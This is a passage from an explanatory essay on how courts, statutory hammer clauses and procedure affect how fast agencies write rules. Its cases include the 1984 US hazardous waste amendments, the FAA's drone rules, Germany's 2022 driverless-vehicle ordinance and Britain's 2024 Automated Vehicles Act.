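- whose interests the delay harms, and how badly
- the principle that a delay can be unreasonable even if the agency acted in good faith

Judges often find a delay of two or three years too long, particularly when lives are at risk. In 1983 a court ruled that three years was too long to wait for a rule on workers' exposure to ethylene oxide, a dangerous gas, and ordered the regulator to propose one within 30 days. But in *TRAC* itself, the court accepted a five-year delay in deciding whether a telephone company had to repay its customers.

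A statutory deadline strengthens the plaintiff's case, although courts disagree about how much. Some federal appeals courts hold that they must order an agency to act once it has missed the deadline. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., which hears many of these cases, still weighs the six considerations. In 1991 it refused to order the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act on a drug company's application that had waited beyond a 180-day limit. The FDA was late with every such application, so an order would only have moved that company to the front of the queue.

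Even a plaintiff who wins gets only a new date, because a court cannot tell the agency what the rule must contain. Agencies take these dates more seriously than statutory ones. Atherley found that agencies met nearly 80% of just under 600 court-set deadlines. For example, in 1993 a union and a consumer group asked the federal workplace safety agency to limit exposure to hexavalent chromium, an industrial chemical harmful to inhale. The agency agreed to write a rule but delayed it. A first lawsuit failed, and a second succeeded in 2002. The two sides then agreed on dates for a proposal in 2004 and a final rule in 2006, and the agency met both.

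The 80% figure probably overstates judges' power. More than 500 of the court-set deadlines applied to two agencies, the Interior Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had long experience of such cases. A date an agency negotiates after years of work is also more realistic than one legislators choose before the work begins. The chromium rule still took almost thirteen years from the first request.

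### Hammer clauses and the waste law of 1984

A hammer clause is a part of a statute that automatically puts a default rule into force if the agency misses its deadline, so nobody has to sue.

After years of frustration with EPA, Congress used several methods to get rules written in the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984. The amendments set the agency at least 44 deadlines (Mastrodimos 2023). For the most important ones, Congress itself wrote the provisions that would apply if EPA missed the deadline. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments*, a law journal article, says the text often reads more like an agency's regulations than a statute.

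The best-known hammers concerned burying hazardous waste. EPA had to decide which wastes companies could still bury and how they had to treat them first. If it missed the deadline for any of the earliest groups of wastes, the act banned companies from disposing of that group on land. Another hammer covered businesses that produced between 100 and 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month. If EPA did not write rules for them by 31 March 1986, requirements already in the act would apply.

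The table compares the deadlines with the dates on which EPA published its rules, three of which appear in J. J. Keller's compliance reference *Purpose and scope*.

| Subject | Deadline | EPA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Small producers of waste | 31 March 1986 | 24 March 1986 |
| Solvents and dioxins | 8 November 1986 | 7 November 1986 |
| The "California list", which included liquid wastes containing cyanides or certain metals | 8 July 1987 | 8 July 1987 |
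| The first third of the other listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | 17 August 1988 |

This record is remarkable for an agency that missed 256 of 338 deadlines under the Clean Air Act. The same law also required EPA to issue standards by 1 March 1985 for certain underground tanks that held hazardous waste, but that deadline had no hammer. EPA missed it, and an environmental group had to take the agency to court. Since the agency, the statute and the period were the same, the hammers probably caused much of the difference.

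A hammer provision changes companies' incentives as well as the agency's. A chemical manufacturer that dislikes regulation normally gains from delay. But if a total ban takes effect when the agency fails to write the rules in time, the manufacturer needs the agency to finish and has a reason to supply data quickly.

EPA also had a head start. When the president signed the amendments, EPA (1984) said it had already begun work on a ban for wastes that could not be safely disposed of on land. Even so, it had no treatment standards ready for many of the wastes in the 1988 group. A milder default applied to those wastes until May 1990, when they faced a full ban. The default still let companies bury some of them under certain conditions.

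Under a 1990 law on food labels, the FDA's own proposed rules would become binding if it did not finish the final rules within 24 months. The FDA substantially met the deadline, which was unusual for it. But the legal scholar Elizabeth Magill found in a case study that the agency neglected other duties, left decisions to junior staff and arguably had too little time for some scientific questions.

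A statutory hammer, a default rule that takes effect if an agency misses its deadline, would be hard to use for automated driving because the default has to be sensible. A ban on burying a particular waste is clear and protects the public. A legislature could ban or allow all driverless cars by default, but neither rule would test whether a car can detect a pedestrian. A ban would give companies a reason to help the agency finish its rules, but it would also punish them for the agency's delay and might keep safer cars off the road.

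Wu instead proposes rewarding an agency that meets its deadline with less strict judicial review of its rule, or none. Wu argues that this suits agencies that lack staff and share the legislature's goals, because it saves them the cost of defending the rule. The proposal is doubtful for safety standards, because weaker review would remove one chance to catch errors like NHTSA's estimate for airbags.

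### Small drones: a deadline and 5,000 exemptions

In February 2012 the US Congress ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to bring civilian drones safely into the national airspace by 30 September 2015. The law set no consequence for missing the deadline. Hobbyists could fly under a separate provision, but the FAA held that businesses needed its permission.

That position was open to doubt. The FAA had fined a drone operator, Raphael Pirker, $10,000 for allegedly reckless flying at the University of Virginia in 2011. In March 2014 a judge threw out the fine because no binding rule covered such drones. The full NTSB, which hears appeals in these cases, reversed the decision that November, holding that a drone is an aircraft and so the ban on reckless flying applied. For eight months, commercial operators could reasonably have believed that their flights were legal, much as Calo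 and Smith had believed that self-driving cars were.

Section 333 of the 2012 law let the government approve some drones before the general rules were ready. In September 2014 the FAA granted the first exemptions to six film and television companies. Their operators had to hold a pilot's licence, keep the drone in sight and inspect it before each flight. The FAA went on to grant more than 5,000 exemptions in about two years. These gave businesses a legal way to fly, but each one took staff time that the agency could have spent on the general rule. The licence requirement also meant that a roof inspector had to learn to fly an aeroplane, or hire someone who could, to operate a lightweight drone.

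The FAA announced its small-drone rule on 21 June 2016, almost nine months late, and it took effect that August. The delay was shorter than the average that Gersen and O'Connell found, and less than a quarter of California's 39 months. The rule applied to drones under 55 pounds and initially required them to:

- stay within the operator's sight
- fly only in daylight or twilight, and normally no higher than 400 feet
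- go no faster than 100 miles an hour
- keep away from the air above people who were not involved in the flight

A general rule could serve far more people than exemptions could. Operators needed to pass a written test but no longer needed a pilot's licence. About 20,000 people held the new certificate by the end of 2016, and about 69,000 a year later.

The FAA limited the drone's weight, speed and height and relied on the operator to see and avoid other aircraft, so it did not have to write a technical standard for the drone itself. This made the rule much easier to write. Nevada had made rule-writing easier for its motor vehicle department in the same way, by setting aside detailed safety standards. But it also meant that the FAA had finished only the easier part of what Congress had ordered it to do by 2015.

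### Drones that fly out of sight

Drone deliveries and pipeline inspections make little commercial sense if a person has to watch the drone the whole way. Once the drone is out of sight, something else must detect a low-flying helicopter and avoid it. The FAA allowed out-of-sight flights through individual waivers and exemptions while it worked on a general rule.

An advisory committee gave the FAA its recommendations in March 2022. One of the hardest questions was who should give way. The committee wanted drones near the ground to have priority over aircraft that did not broadcast their position, and pilots' groups objected. Engineering alone could not settle the dispute, because it was partly about whether drone companies or private pilots should pay for equipment and bear the risk.

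In May 2024 Congress set new deadlines that required the FAA to propose a rule within four months and finish it within 16 months of the proposal. The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, almost eleven months late, which made the final rule due on 7 December 2026.

A presidential order of June 2025 told the FAA to publish the proposal within 30 days, and the FAA published it two months after the order. The order may have hurried the last stage, but the agency must already have written most of the text, which ran to hundreds of pages. The proposal covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds that fly no higher than 400 feet. Manufacturers would declare that their drones meet industry standards that the FAA has accepted. The final rule will therefore need technical standards of its own before companies can make full use of it.

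### Germany's eleven months

Germany's act on autonomous driving took effect on 28 July 2021. It allows driverless vehicles (SAE International's Level 4) to operate in approved areas. The act gave the transport ministry power to write the technical rules but set no deadline. The federal cabinet approved the rules as an ordinance in February 2022, the chamber representing the states agreed in May, and the ordinance took effect on 1 July 2022.

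A company needs three approvals under the scheme. The Federal Motor Transport Authority examines the vehicle, an authority under state law approves the area where it will run, and the vehicle must then be registered. The manufacturer has to supply a safety concept, a hazard analysis, and evidence that the vehicle is secure against hacking. If something goes wrong, the vehicle must be able to put itself into a state of minimal risk.

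The ordinance also places continuing duties on the people who run the vehicles. A qualified "technical supervisor" must be available to switch the vehicle off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, for example when a parked lorry blocks its lane. The supervisor does not have to watch the road constantly, which avoids some of the problem Uber's backup driver had in Tempe. The owner must have the vehicle checked each day before it sets off and fully inspected every 90 days.

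Companies made little use of the scheme at first. In November 2022 the federal authority approved a driverless parking system from Mercedes-Benz and Bosch for one garage at Stuttgart airport. Passenger projects, such as those in Hamburg and near Frankfurt, were still tests with a safety driver on board in 2025. Companies in Germany no longer had to wait for rules, but they still had to build a vehicle that could pass the approval process and a service that earned enough to pay for a supervisor and frequent inspections.

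### Britain's pilots before principles

Britain took longer to prepare its law. Two official law reform bodies, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, spent more than three years reviewing the law on automated vehicles and reported in January 2022. The Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024.

The act requires the government to publish a "statement of safety principles", which officials will use when they decide whether a vehicle may drive itself. The principles must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer overall. The act sets no deadline for the statement. In June 2025, more than a year after the act passed, the government first asked for evidence on what the statement should contain. It planned to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027.

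That June the government also brought forward a separate part of the act, on permits for automated taxi and bus services, so that passengers could use them before the full scheme was ready. It aimed to start pilots without a safety driver in spring 2026. It consulted on the permits from July to September 2025. Wayve and Uber, and separately Waymo, announced plans for services in London.

A permit can last up to five years. The government must consult the emergency services and local traffic authorities before granting one, and a taxi-like service also needs the consent of the area's taxi licensing body. This gives a city more say than San Francisco had over its robotaxis. But the pilots were to begin before there was a national statement of how safe a vehicle must be, so officials would have to judge the first services case by case, much as the FAA did with its early drone exemptions.

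### Four explanations for speed

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Rules | Date in the law | Penalty for delay | Technical basis at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on burying waste | Yes | Yes | EPA had begun work | First two groups on time |
| US small drones | Yes | No | Simple limits on weight, height and distance | Almost 9 months late |
| US drones out of sight | Yes | No | A committee's report, with a dispute over who gives way | Proposal almost 11 months late |
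| German driverless vehicles | No | No | An existing system of vehicle approval | Finished in 11 months |
| British safety principles | No | No | A detailed legal plan but no agreed measure of safety | Full scheme planned more than 3 years after the act |

*A binding date* is not enough. Both sets of drone rules and California's deployment rules had one and were late, while Germany got its rules written without one. Authorities can also keep postponing a date. Sylvester (2024) describes a federal identity-card law that agencies would begin to enforce in May 2025, 17 years after the first compliance deadline. But a date gives plaintiffs a stronger case in court, and Gersen and O'Connell's 100 days are a real gain.

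*A penalty for delay* has the best evidence, because the waste law allows a comparison within one agency. But the evidence comes from few cases, since Congress has rarely used such penalties, and it may have chosen subjects where it knew the agency could finish.

A ready technical draft explains more of the pattern than a deadline does. German officials could add driverless vehicles to a system that already examined cars before sale, and they had a text ready for the cabinet within seven months. The FAA first finished the rule that needed the least new engineering. The order in which the EU's AI standards are arriving also fits this explanation. Britain's experience suggests that legal preparation can't replace technical work, since its law reformers had worked out who would be responsible for a crash but left the measure of safety for later.

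Differences in procedure weaken the comparison with Germany. American agencies must publish a proposal, answer comments and often send the text to the White House for review. California spent 13 months on formal steps alone, longer than Germany took for the whole ordinance.

*Staff with money* is the hardest explanation to test, because researchers rarely know how many people worked on a rule. In Yackee and Yackee's data, the size of the Interior Department's budget and Washington staff made no clear difference to whether a statute produced a rule. Workload did seem to matter, since a statute was less likely to lead to a rule if it passed in a year when the department was proposing many other rules. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, likewise treat missed deadlines as a management problem, because an agency must fit its rules within its capacity and what is politically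 possible.

Total budgets may therefore matter less than whether anyone is free to write the rule. Nevada's motor vehicle department put other projects aside to write its 2012 rule. A small department can do that once for a subject its director favours, but not for every statute with a deadline. Nor could the FDA put other work aside for each generic drug application when all of them were late. Extra staff would have shortened the FDA's backlog, while a court order could only have changed which applications it reviewed first.
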